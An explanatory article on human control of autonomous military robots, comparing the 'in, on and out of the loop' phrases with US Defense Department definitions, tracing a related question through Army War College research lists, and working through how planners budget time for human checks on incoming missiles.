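# Human Control of Autonomous Robotic Systems in Military Strategy

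## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

Human control of autonomous robotic systems concerns how much of the decision to use force a person keeps when a machine can find, choose and attack a target. These machines include missiles that search for their own targets, guns that defend ships and bases, and uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles. Bunker (2015), in *Colloquium Brief*, a US Army War College summary of a conference on military robots, reports fair agreement that a robot is a technology that needs sensors, artificial intelligence and tools to do its work. He found much less agreement on how far people must take part when an armed robot fires.

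Officers, lawyers and campaigners usually describe the human's role with three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system acts against a target only after a person approves that action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets, and after activation a person either cannot intervene or is not expected to.

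The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a circuit of measurement and correction. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA and divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop" came later, as machines took over tasks that people still monitored.

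### One engagement in three modes

An attack has roughly five steps: detect something, identify it, decide whether to attack it, fire, and assess the result. The US Navy's Phalanx Close-In Weapon System shows how a person's role in these steps can change while the weapon stays the same. Phalanx is a large Gatling gun that protects a ship from missiles and aircraft at short range. The Navy has deployed it since 1980 and has used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Normally a sailor controls it directly (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). When more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could.

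The table describes a gun of this general kind facing a single incoming missile. In the last column, which is hypothetical, the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode with nobody at the console.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar finds the missile | Radar finds the missile | Radar finds the missile |
| Identify | Software proposes a classification and the operator checks it | Software classifies and the operator watches | Software classifies |
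| Decide | Operator approves the attack | Software selects the target and the operator can veto it | Software selects the target |
| Fire | Gun fires after approval | Gun fires unless the operator stops it | Gun fires |
| Assess | Operator judges the result and approves any further burst | Software judges the result and the gun may fire again unless the operator stops it | Software judges the result and the gun may fire again |

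In practice, the first two modes differ most when the operator does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire without approval, so if the operator is distracted or uncertain, a missile may hit the ship. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, and the same inaction may let it fire on a friendly aircraft. The choice between the two depends largely on which mistake a commander fears more.

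The sailor who turns the switch also makes a decision, which covers every missile that arrives until somebody turns the switch back. Horowitz counts this as human judgment over the use of force, along with the ship's command's earlier decision to authorize the gun. A recurring question in this subject is whether a decision about a period of time can substitute for a decision about a target.

### Command, control and Boyd's cycle

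Command is an officer's authority over forces and responsibility for what they do. Control is the exercise of that authority through people, procedures and equipment, including the staff, radios and computers that transmit orders and reports. Militaries usually combine the terms as "command and control", but an officer may command a drone, having sent it and being responsible for what it does, without controlling it from minute to minute.

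Mission command means stating the purpose and limits of a task and leaving the method to subordinates. For example, a commander tells a company to hold a bridge until dark and explains why, but lets the company decide where to dig in. The approach suits forces that may lose contact with headquarters. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) describes how Australian air doctrine provides for such a loss of contact through centralized command and decentralized execution, and adds that this depends on a shared understanding of the commander's intent.

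Multi-domain operations is the US Army's concept of combining actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace against a capable opponent. For example, a satellite might find an enemy radar, a cyber team might disrupt it and a ground launcher might destroy it. One attack can involve several machines and several people, each of whom decides part of it.

The observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. A combatant observes the situation, orients by interpreting it through experience and expectation, decides on a response, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent responding to circumstances that have already passed.

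Many people now take "the loop" in "human in the loop" to be Boyd's, although Pedelty's usage came from engineering. The confusion matters because a machine repeats Boyd's cycle. The legal writers William Marra and Sonia McNeil, cited by DiNapoli, use the cycle but consider it too simple to label a human just "in" or "out" of it, since a machine may complete it hundreds or thousands of times in a single mission. Boyd's cycle also brought speed into the debate. Bunker reported that by 2015 the debate weighed combat cycles too fast for human thought against the conviction that only people should decide to kill people.

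### The US policy definitions

American policy uses different terms. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons, never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the original 2012 directive, says the office left the phrase out on purpose.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" from the 2012 phrase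 "human operator". The change has little effect, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

By "specific target group", the department means a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and not a model of tank. A weapon sent against the four tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, because an officer has selected the targets. If the officer instead sends it to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the officer has selected only a category and the software chooses the tanks.

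Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop, and autonomous weapons without supervision to a human out of the loop. But the policy has two main classes, not three, because operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the policy, even with an alert crew beside it, though many people reserve that term for machines that nobody watches. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so switching vocabularies does not by itself end the confusion.

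The definitions may also change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's advancing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the update is due within 90 days of June 5, with a review every year after that.

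### Where the two vocabularies come apart

The homing missile is the standard example of a weapon that is hard to classify. A pilot picks out an enemy bomber and fires a "fire and forget" missile. The pilot decided to attack, which puts a human in the loop. After launch, the missile turns on its seeker and homes in without further help from the pilot, which people describe as a human out of the loop. Both descriptions are accurate because they apply to different stages of the attack.

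The Department of Defense classes such munitions as semi-autonomous only if crews rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile and what they know about the surrounding airspace, so an inspector could not determine it from the hardware alone.

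Horowitz extends the case with an imagined missile that uses AI-enabled targeting in an area where communications do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches with a computer-vision algorithm and attacks what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He considers this much the same as firing an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile already in service, except that the seeker is smarter. He is right about accountability, since in both cases a particular person chose to fire. But his comparison overlooks a distinction in the directive's definitions, under which a missile is semi-autonomous if the pilot launches it at a particular flight of bombers and autonomous if the pilot launches it to look for any enemy bombers in the area. Two identical missiles launched from the same aircraft could therefore fall into different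 policy classes, even though the loop phrases would describe them in the same way.

"In the loop" is also an imprecise description of semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, the software of such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and determine when to fire, provided the operator decides which to engage. The human in the loop may therefore make only that decision, and may depend on the machine for all the information behind it.

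The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) detects and tracks incoming rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimeter shells at them. An operator certifies the target, but usually has very little time before the gun fires. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described the job as pressing a button to authorize the weapon to track, target and destroy, at about the limit of human reaction. The operator is formally in the loop, but some critics say that a person with so little time is really out of it.

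The policy's terms do not cover mines, because the directive does not apply to them. But a sea mine that waits for months and explodes under a passing ship, with no sailor watching, is a clear example of a weapon with the human out of the loop.

### The case against the loop words

Horowitz would drop the phrases, mainly because they falsely suggest that humans continuously oversee each weapon in combat. Even ordinary guided weapons do not have such oversight. For example, nobody supervises a radar-guided missile in its last seconds, which was already true before AI came into the discussion.

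Horowitz also argues that speakers confuse the operational level, where officers approve missions, with the tactical level, where individual weapons are fired. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes that fly alongside crewed fighters, with a pilot overseeing any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft identify the bombers and launch missiles by themselves. A human made the decision at the operational level and is accountable for it, but no human took part at the tactical level. An official who promises that there will always be a human in the loop may mean that a human will approve each mission, while the audience thinks a human will fire each weapon.

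Horowitz wants the Pentagon to adopt these weapons faster, and he thinks the phrases frighten officials away from systems that policy allows. His point about the two levels does not depend on that aim. However, his substitute term, "human judgment", is even vaguer than the loop phrases about when the person acted, because it covers both a sailor who approves a single burst and a commander who approved a mission hours earlier.

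DiNapoli instead asks which decision the loop contains. His example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when the traffic ahead slows. If the relevant process is driving, the driver is in the loop, because he or she steers and chooses when to use the system. The same driver in the same car is on the loop if the relevant process is keeping speed and distance, which the driver only monitors.

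The labels are also hard to apply to uncrewed wingmen, where the stakes are higher. A pilot who gives them a single order could be described as in, on or out of the loop, depending on whose view is used. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays" for a formation of uncrewed ones. DiNapoli doubts whether that puts the pilot in the loop, since a football coordinator who calls a play is not usually considered to be in it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has said that a human who gives only the initial order is out of the loop. James Baker argued in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop somehow, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

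These terms become harder to apply as the system being described gets larger. CSIS wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system to cover the whole kill chain, meaning the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and not just the munition. The chain contains many decisions, and a person could be in the loop for some of them and out of it for the rest.

DiNapoli's best objection is probably that the phrases indicate that a person is present but set no standard for what that person must understand or be able to do. He borrows the example of an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. He also cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who listed nine roles that humans play in automated decisions, including correcting the machine's errors, taking the blame, and being a "warm body" whose presence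 preserves a job. A person in any of the nine roles would satisfy a rule that required only a human in the loop.

He also argues that the phrases draw attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors and injuring 48 others. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The accident supports the narrower point that an investigator who considers only the operator's position can miss a design flaw that existed before the ship sailed. It involved a steering console rather than a weapon, and is evidence of a bad interface more than of a bad metaphor.

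DiNapoli's remaining objection is that the loop makes people describe themselves by their position relative to a machine, when war is a human activity. This is more a moral preference than a finding about how the words mislead. DiNapoli wants to replace them with "meaningful human control", but Horowitz rejects that phrase because he thinks it requires a level of supervision that many existing weapons would not meet.

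### Why the words survive

Even DiNapoli grants that the phrases have some appeal as a simple way to describe how a person relates to an automated process, and that they may work for a single, isolated, well-defined decision.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward but thinks it arguably makes sense there. It works because the commitment specifies the decision and who makes it. The review is a Defense Department document, so DiNapoli overstates when he writes that the loop exists nowhere in the department's policy, though it is absent from the directive on autonomous weapons.

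Statements can also seem to conflict when the speakers are discussing different rules. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Horowitz says that the directive contains no such requirement. Both can be right. The department's press release at the time referred to rules of engagement, the orders that set when forces may fire, and these can require human approval for one type of operation even when general policy does not.

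A planner learns very little from "there is a human in the loop" unless the writer also says what the human controls. "A sailor approves each burst" and "a commander approves the mission, and nobody can recall the missile" are both clear, and a reader can attach the loop label to either without much risk of error.

### An Australian scheme with three dimensions

Visser, writing about air power for the Royal Australian Air Force, keeps the loop terms and adds two other descriptions. He defines autonomy as the ability to carry out tasks toward a commander's intent with minimal input and no further guidance.

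The dimension Visser calls command autonomy concerns the commander's work. Software might interpret data, propose courses of action and help a unit that has lost contact with headquarters keep to its orders. Visser accepts this as support if a human keeps the authority, because command carries responsibility and accountability. Functional autonomy concerns the tasks a machine performs, including lethal ones. He cites a Ukrainian anti-drone system that finds and tracks Shahed attack drones and calculates how to hit them. The remaining dimension is the operator's place in the loop. He wants a person there for four reasons: deciding what matters most is subjective, the intent to strike is a human judgment, high-stakes control calls for human discretion, and people react in unexpected ways that can unsettle an enemy.

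Separating the dimensions is useful because they can vary independently. Phalanx in automatic mode has a great deal of functional autonomy and no command autonomy, with a sailor on the loop. By contrast, a headquarters program might draw up the target list for a gun that a soldier fires by remote control. The gun would have almost no functional autonomy and the soldier would be in the loop, but software would have shaped the most important choice, the choice of targets. Someone using only the loop terms would conclude that the remotely fired gun is more closely controlled than Phalanx.

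Visser applies the scheme to three invented missions. In the first, two F-35A fighters lose most of their communications on the way to strike a hardened facility. The pilots weigh fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders, and decide to continue. Once released, their cruise missiles refine the approach and aim point by themselves while the aircraft withdraw. In the second, uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bats recommend a change of formation during an attack on air defenses. The mission commander lets them make the small maneuvers but keeps authority over lethal force. In the third, two surveillance aircraft re-rank their own sensor tasks when hostile ships appear, and a person decides whether to request a strike.

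Visser wrote every story so that a human keeps the final say, so the stories illustrate his preference but do not test it. He gives no scale for either kind of autonomy. The F-35A mission also raises the homing missile issue again, because the pilots are in the loop only until release and nobody is in it afterwards. His scheme describes that strike better than a single label would, but anyone who fills in the third dimension still has to specify which decision the loop contains.

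## How did human control of robots get onto the US Army's research list?

The US Army War College, which prepares officers for strategic posts, included human control of robots in its *Key Strategic Issues List 2018-2020* (KSIL) in 2018. In issue 2.9, one of 223 on the list, the college asked for an assessment of whether the Army could command its forces on a battlefield shared with robots, some with a human in the loop and some without.

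The college published the list in August 2018 for its own students, faculty and fellows, and for outside researchers looking for a topic useful to the Army. By then it had been issuing such lists for over a decade.

### How the college chose its questions

The US Army War College applied three criteria. An issue was relevant if research on it could change the Army's actions or policies, which ruled out topics that would only supply background. It was a priority if it reflected the strategic guidance of the Department of Defense, the joint force and the Army, along with the advice of defense scholars and military experts. It was suitable if War College students and similar researchers could do the work. The college suggested that highly technical issues, which need extensive data collection and specialized or perishable expertise, might belong with other organizations.

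It drew up the list with Army headquarters, the Army's major commands, the joint community and other government agencies. It also invited suggestions at any time and printed the telephone numbers of two officers who would take them.

Some issues on the list were special interest topics of the Chief of Staff of the Army, the service's senior officer, and the college promised to study these in its own research projects. The compilers set them in bold italics. Plain-text copies of the list lose that formatting, so they do not show whether issue 2.9 was one of these topics.

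The US Army War College did not print who proposed each issue, so the list does not show whether a particular command asked for issue 2.9. The most likely source is the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The compilers placed extracts from it above each theme, and the text above issue 2.9's theme includes a promise to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy, artificial intelligence and machine learning. An Army that expected to buy such machines had good reason to ask whether its commanders could handle them. Robots were also a familiar subject at the college, which had published Bunker's conference summary three years earlier.

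For the next edition, the US Army War College (2020) kept the three criteria and explained how it set its wider research priorities. Its staff spent months discussing which strategic problems the Army had traditionally struggled with, was facing, and was likely to face. They chose four research areas: assessing threats and partners, forecasting change, conducting campaigns and war, and managing and leading the Army. The college did not assign individual questions to areas, but the command of robots could fall under any of the last three.

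Issue 2.9 fits the suitability criterion awkwardly. A researcher studying how well a headquarters commands a mixed force of robots would want results from exercises and trials, which require the kind of data collection the college preferred to leave to others. A student could still study doctrine, interview commanders and reason from past cases, but this would assess the Army's plans for commanding robots more than its ability to do so.

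### What issue 2.9 asked

The US Army War College assumed that the battlefield would contain robots with no human in the loop, and asked whether the Army could "execute mission command and control" there. It did not ask whether the Army, or anyone else, should field them.

That phrase conflates command and control, which every headquarters exercises, with mission command, which is only one way of exercising it. A researcher could study command and control by looking at radios, staffs and approval procedures, but a researcher studying mission command would have to ask whether a robot can be a subordinate in that sense. The compilers did not indicate which they wanted, so either choice would have been reasonable.

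The compilers divided battlefield machines into unmanned systems, semi-autonomous robots and autonomous robots. They explained "semi-autonomous" as human in the loop and "autonomous" as no human in the loop. The first category overlaps with the other two, because no robot has a crew aboard. The compilers presumably used "unmanned systems" to mean machines that a person steers from a distance.

The scheme has no category for a human on the loop, such as the sailor beside a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fires without approval, so it does not fit "human in the loop", but "no human in the loop" would group it with a weapon that nobody can recall. The Pentagon directive's "operator-supervised" class would have filled the gap, but the compilers did not borrow it.

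This omission matters more in a study of command than in a study of hardware. A supervised robot needs a person with attention to spare and a link that can carry an order to stop. If an enemy jams the link, the robot may keep working with nobody able to intervene, which moves the human from on the loop to out of the loop. The Army developed its multi-domain concept for capable opponents, who can be expected to try jamming. A researcher who followed the wording of issue 2.9 would have had no category for supervised robots, the machines whose human control is most likely to change during a battle.

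The explanations in brackets also treat the policy terms and the loop terms as equivalent, although the two sets of terms classify some weapons, such as the homing missile, differently. In the college's scheme, a semi-autonomous system has a human in the loop, but the compilers did not specify for which decision.

On the other hand, they wrote "robotic systems" rather than "weapons", so the question is broader than most of the debate about autonomous weapons. A supply truck that drives itself to a forward unit is an autonomous robot. Controlling it involves no decision to attack, but a commander still has to know where it is, who may redirect it and what it will do if the road is blocked.

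The words "friendly and adversary" widened the topic again. An Army headquarters has to command its own troops while enemy robots search for them, and to tell the two sides' machines apart. The wording doesn't make clear whether the phrase applies to all three categories or only to unmanned systems.

### What changed in 2020

Colonel Steve Cunningham led the revision, which the college published in July 2020 as the list for 2021 and 2022. General James McConville, then Chief of Staff, signed the foreword with the college's commandant. The front matter contains nothing about special interest topics. The robot question stayed on the list with most of its wording unchanged.

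| | 2018 list, issue 2.9 | 2020 list, "Multi-Domain" topic 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Army should be able to execute | "mission command and control" | "command and control" |
| Whose unmanned systems | "friendly and adversary" | Not specified |
| Robots that need a person's approval | Semi-autonomous, human in the loop | Same |
| Robots that do not | Autonomous, no human in the loop | Same |
| Robots that a person watches and can stop | No category | No category |
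| Heading | Effectiveness in complex operational environments | Multi-Domain |

Dropping "mission" from "mission command" made the question clearer. In 2018 the US Army War College asked in issue 2.9 how well the Army could execute mission command among robots. In issue 5.11, under a different theme, it asked whether mission command was relevant and practical on a multi-domain battlefield. If the answer to 5.11 had been no, much of issue 2.9 would no longer have mattered. The 2020 list places the two questions next to each other. Topic 4 concerns "the mission command philosophy" and topic 5 concerns command and control, so a researcher can study topic 5 without first assuming that mission command works.

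The removal of "friendly and adversary" is harder to explain. It may have been done to tidy the wording, since a battlefield that "includes" robots can include the enemy's. But a reader of the shorter version is more likely to think only of the Army's own machines. Enemy drones were still covered in topic 18 under the same heading, where the US Army War College asked how vulnerable bases were to new technologies such as unmanned aircraft and robots. But an answer to that question would not tell a commander how to direct troops among hostile machines.

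The question moved to a new heading because the 2020 list had a new layout. The second half of that list follows the Army Vision, a 2018 statement of what the Army should be able to do by 2028, which includes fighting in several domains. The statement also says that the Army will rely on "manned and unmanned" combat vehicles and aircraft. The US Army War College quoted the Army's plan to be capable of multi-domain operations in one theater by 2028 and in several by 2035. The question now had something like a deadline, which it had lacked in 2018.

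The question's survival on the list does not necessarily mean that commanders still wanted an answer. The college started each revision from the previous edition, so a question could also last because nobody had a reason to remove it. In 2020 the college also kept questions about how gerrymandering affects the Army and how childhood obesity affects recruiting.

### Related questions on the same lists

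Both editions include a comparison of crewed aircraft with remotely piloted or autonomous ones in similar roles. The US Army War College wanted to know the operational impact and cost of each. Procurement questions usually take this form, in which the human is one component that a buyer might replace.

In 2020 the US Army War College added a similar comparison for vehicles, under the heading "Changing Character of Warfare". It asked for the "operational impact, morality, and or cost" of manned, remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous vehicles. The 2018 list had an ethical question about enhancing soldiers' abilities, but none of its questions about autonomous machines concerned morality. Adding morality was a modest change, because the words "and or" allowed a student to compare only costs and still answer the question as written.

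The vehicle comparison also uses a different scale from topic 5. It lists remote piloting as a separate level, while topic 5 has only the vague category "unmanned systems". Neither has a level for supervised machines. The different scales suggest that the compilers gathered questions from several contributors and did not try to make the terms consistent.

In both editions, the college wanted researchers to assess the scope and impact of "autonomous rules and actions across the defense enterprise", the most obscure of the related entries. It did not define the phrase. "Autonomous rules" could be rules that software applies by itself, such as one that reorders spare parts when stocks run low, or rules that people write to govern autonomous machines. "Defense enterprise" normally includes the department's offices and depots as well as its fighting units, which favors the first reading. If that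 reading is correct, the college was asking about human control in places where there are no weapons.

Other 2018 issues covered parts of the command problem without mentioning robots. For example, the US Army War College asked how cuts to large headquarters had affected the Army's ability to direct dispersed forces, and how units would cope with very rapid changes in who supports whom. It also asked how the Air Force's system for commanding across domains would fit with the Army's network. A commander with a mixed force of robots would face all these difficulties, so a good answer to issue 2.9 would have drawn on several other entries.

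### What a place on the list shows

The college listed over 200 issues in each edition and stated both times that they were not in priority order. Issue 2.9's number therefore did not indicate its priority relative to issue 2.1, or to issue 2.8, which was about whether the Army saves money by hiring private security companies that meet a certain standard.

The US Army War College and the people it consulted apparently considered the question open and worth answering. The word "assess" doesn't imply that they thought the Army was failing, since it was the college's standard verb. The college also used it for the impact of "lawfare", the use of law as a weapon, and for the concept of logistics without supplies.

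Listing a topic also did not guarantee that anyone would research it. The commandant encouraged students and outside researchers to take on the difficult issues, but they could choose whether to do so. The college committed its own projects in advance only for the Chief of Staff's special interest topics.

### From the KSIL to the annual estimate

The US Army War College's *Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* succeeded the KSIL, and the college's page for the series still labels it "formerly" the KSIL. Unlike the old lists, the estimate pairs research questions with essays by college faculty about regions and institutions.

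The US Army War College published the questions for the 2024 estimate separately, in *A Compendium to the 2024 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2024). Most of them have a named sponsor, which is an improvement on the KSIL. Researchers can see which office wants the answer and ask that office to clarify the question. A named sponsor is also better evidence of demand than inclusion on an anonymous list.

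In the compendium, parts of the robot question appear under several sponsors, but not in the old wording. The compendium does not use "in the loop", and no entry addresses whether the Army can command a battlefield that mixes machines under different degrees of human control.

The closest entry is "Future of the US Army's Command and Control", sponsored by a strategy office in Army headquarters. The office wanted to know how the Army should change its command processes, organizations and systems, or its mission command philosophy, to bring its capabilities together. Suggested subtopics include the value and limits of artificial intelligence and how an enemy might contest American command. The compilers had dropped the enemy from the robot question in 2020. This entry includes the enemy again, as part of the discussion of command, but does not mention enemy robots.

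In the US Army War College compendium, US Army Forces Command, then responsible for preparing units to deploy, asked what role mission command and massed unmanned systems would play over the next five to 15 years. It listed both alongside electronic warfare and quantum computing but did not ask how mission command would work with massed unmanned systems. Another entry, on contested airspace, raises the problem of keeping American forces from destroying friendly unmanned systems.

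US Space Command was the most direct about autonomous weapons. It asked how friendly, hostile and commercial users would employ them in space, and what it should design now to prepare. This wording closely resembles the older phrase "friendly and adversary", with companies added, but it concerns orbit rather than the land battlefield of issue 2.9.

Ethics gets much more space in the 2024 compendium than it did in 2020, when the only mention was the single word "morality". One entry covers the moral implications of autonomous weapons, accountability for them and the case for international rules. In another, the Army's cyber command asked about the ethics of effects that artificial intelligence informs or drives, and requested recommendations on rules of engagement and on certifying systems after testing. Those recommendations would be more useful to a planner than a general comparison of morality,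 because they could change a document that somebody has to follow.

The US Army War College continued with sponsored questions. Its *Academic Year 2025–26 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* came with 100 of them from 43 organizations, and the 2026–27 edition followed in June 2026 with 105 from 47. Both totals are less than half the number of issues in either KSIL.

In the 2026 list, none of the questions from the combatant commands or the Army's major commands uses the loop phrases, but some still concern robots. The Army's Transformation and Training Command asked how technologies including autonomous robots and swarms of different kinds of robot would affect the Army's ability to deter China in 2045. It also asked which of these technologies the Army could pair with older vehicles and weapons, and what changes to doctrine, training and organization that would require.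 US European Command wanted a study of how the mass use of unmanned systems has changed the way Russia and Ukraine wage war, and suggested examining the effect on command and control as one approach. Researchers could draw evidence for that study from a war in progress, which they could not do for issue 2.9 in 2018.

The Transformation and Training Command also sponsored question 101, "Mission Command", which is the closest of the commands' questions to the old one. It covered how commanders and staffs can bring artificial intelligence into their decisions and command systems while still enabling mission command. It also covered the risks AI poses to trust between senior and subordinate commanders, and whether AI improves or degrades disciplined initiative, a subordinate's freedom to act within the commander's purpose.

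Issue 2.9, from 2018, and question 101 share a concern with mission command. Issue 2.9 was about robots that the commander had to direct on the battlefield. Question 101, which the US Army War College published, is about software inside the headquarters that may influence the orders one officer gives another. In Visser's terms, the Army's interest here has shifted from functional autonomy, the tasks a machine performs, to command autonomy, its part in the commander's work. The two can go wrong independently. A staff might use artificial intelligence without any loss of trust between its officers and still have no reliable way to stop a robot it has sent forward.

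## What does a planner weigh when choosing how much human control to keep?

A planner can choose a different level of human control for each task and each phase of a mission. The same uncrewed aircraft could fly to its area unsupervised, search while an operator watches, and attack only after an officer approves. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2018 briefing for the US Congress, describes autonomy as a spectrum that people can tailor to the mission, the level of risk and the way humans and machines work together. The planner therefore has to choose again when the task or phase changes.

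The table shows how this might work for an invented mission in which an uncrewed aircraft hunts truck-mounted missile launchers.

| Phase | The person's part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | Nobody supervises unless the aircraft reports a fault | A wrong turn costs fuel, and radio silence helps to hide the aircraft |
| Searching | An operator watches and can redirect the search | A false detection costs only time |
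| Attacking a launcher | An officer approves each attack | Civilian trucks look similar, and the launcher needs minutes to prepare |
| Escaping an enemy missile | None, because the aircraft releases decoys by itself | It has only seconds, and a wasted decoy costs little |

In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Scherrenburg argues that people should keep decisions that are hard to predict, may harm civilians, require legal interpretation or need someone to be accountable. Nearly every combat decision meets at least one of these conditions, so they are more useful for ranking decisions by their need for human control than for dividing them between people and machines. He concludes that the threshold for handing a decision to a machine depends on the decision's impact at that moment. His missile defense examples include both operators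 who make the final launch decision and software that launches interceptors by itself, and the same battery could operate either way on different days.

### The inputs

How many targets people can check depends on the number of operators, the time left after the machines' own delays, and the number of targets that arrive in that time. Six missiles spread over an hour are much easier to check than six at once. An operator who also has to answer the radio can check fewer targets.

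Communications determine whether a person's decision reaches the weapon. A sailor beside a gun hardly has to worry about this, but someone supervising an aircraft 500 kilometers away depends on a link that may be slow or jammed by an enemy.

The remaining factors are civilian presence, the harm a wrong shot would cause and the harm a missed shot would allow. They matter most for targets that nobody has time to check. Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that such questions are often very context dependent, and asked how risk and defensive value differ between an undersea drone that hunts submarines and a robot dog with a gun. The drone will meet few civilians under water, while the robot dog may meet them often. The possible harm can also change with where a weapon is used. A ship's gun in the open ocean can hit little besides attackers, but in a harbor it may have an airport behind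 its targets.

### A time budget

In an example with invented numbers, a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometers away. The missile flies at 680 meters per second, about twice the speed of sound, so it will arrive in about 44 seconds. The radar and software take 10 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor takes 14 seconds to reach the missile, which leaves people about 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

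An operator who takes eight seconds to review a target can check only two in the 20 seconds before the last moment to fire. A real crew would have even less time, because that limit lets the interceptor meet the missile just as it arrives, and a crew would want to destroy it farther out.

Now suppose that four missiles approach together with a friendly fighter whose identification transponder has failed. The operator cannot tell the five objects apart without a review, so he or she picks two at random to review. Real operators make mistakes, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every review is correct and every interceptor hits.

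| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the operator checks | 2 | 2 |
| What happens to the other 3 | The system holds fire | The system fires |
| Missiles that get through, on average | 2.4 | 0 |
| Chance of shooting down the friendly fighter | 0 | 60 percent |

Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop changes what happens to unchecked targets from "hold" to "fire". This makes the defense faster, but the operator cannot check or judge any more targets than before.

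The mode on the right also depends on the system delaying its shots at unchecked targets until the 20 seconds are nearly over. If it fires as soon as it has a track, the operator has no time to use their veto.

A simple calculation shows when "fire" is the better default. Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked target is hostile, *M* the cost of missing a hostile one and *W* the cost of shooting a friendly or civilian one. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Firing is therefore cheaper when

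*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

In the example, *p* is 0.8, because four of the five objects are missiles. Firing is the better default as long as losing the fighter would be less than four times as bad as taking a missile hit. With an airliner in the area, *W* rises sharply, and holding fire may become the better default. Nobody has exact values for these harms, and the law of war rules out some shots whatever the ratio. But to write the condition down, a planner must at least state how likely a wrong target is, which the phrase "human on the loop" doesn't specify.

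The default also affects which targets the operator should check first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that when one person supervises several tasks, failing to attend to high-priority ones in time can be catastrophic. Under a "hold" default, where the system fires only with approval, the operator should start with the objects most likely to be missiles, but under a "fire" default, where it fires unless vetoed, those most likely to be friendly should come first. A display that always puts the most threatening target at the top would therefore help the operator under a "hold" default and hinder them under a "fire" default.

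Other changes do allow more checks. Two operators who divide the targets can check four. One operator who needs only five seconds per target can also check four, though such a short review may catch less. Every extra 5.4 kilometers of detection range adds eight seconds, enough for one more check. A remote link that adds two seconds in each direction would use up the spare time, leaving just enough for two checks.

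If the missile flies at 1,700 meters per second, about five times the speed of sound, it covers 30 kilometers in less than 18 seconds. The machines alone take 24 seconds, so the ship cannot stop it in any control mode. To allow people their 20 seconds as well, the radar would have to detect the missile at 75 kilometers. A planner may therefore get more human control from a better-placed radar than from a new rule about approvals.

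### How many robots can one person supervise?

Many robots work for hours and need a person only now and then. For these, the planner needs to know how many one operator can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of robots per operator, called the fan-out (FO), is

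FO = NT/IT + 1.

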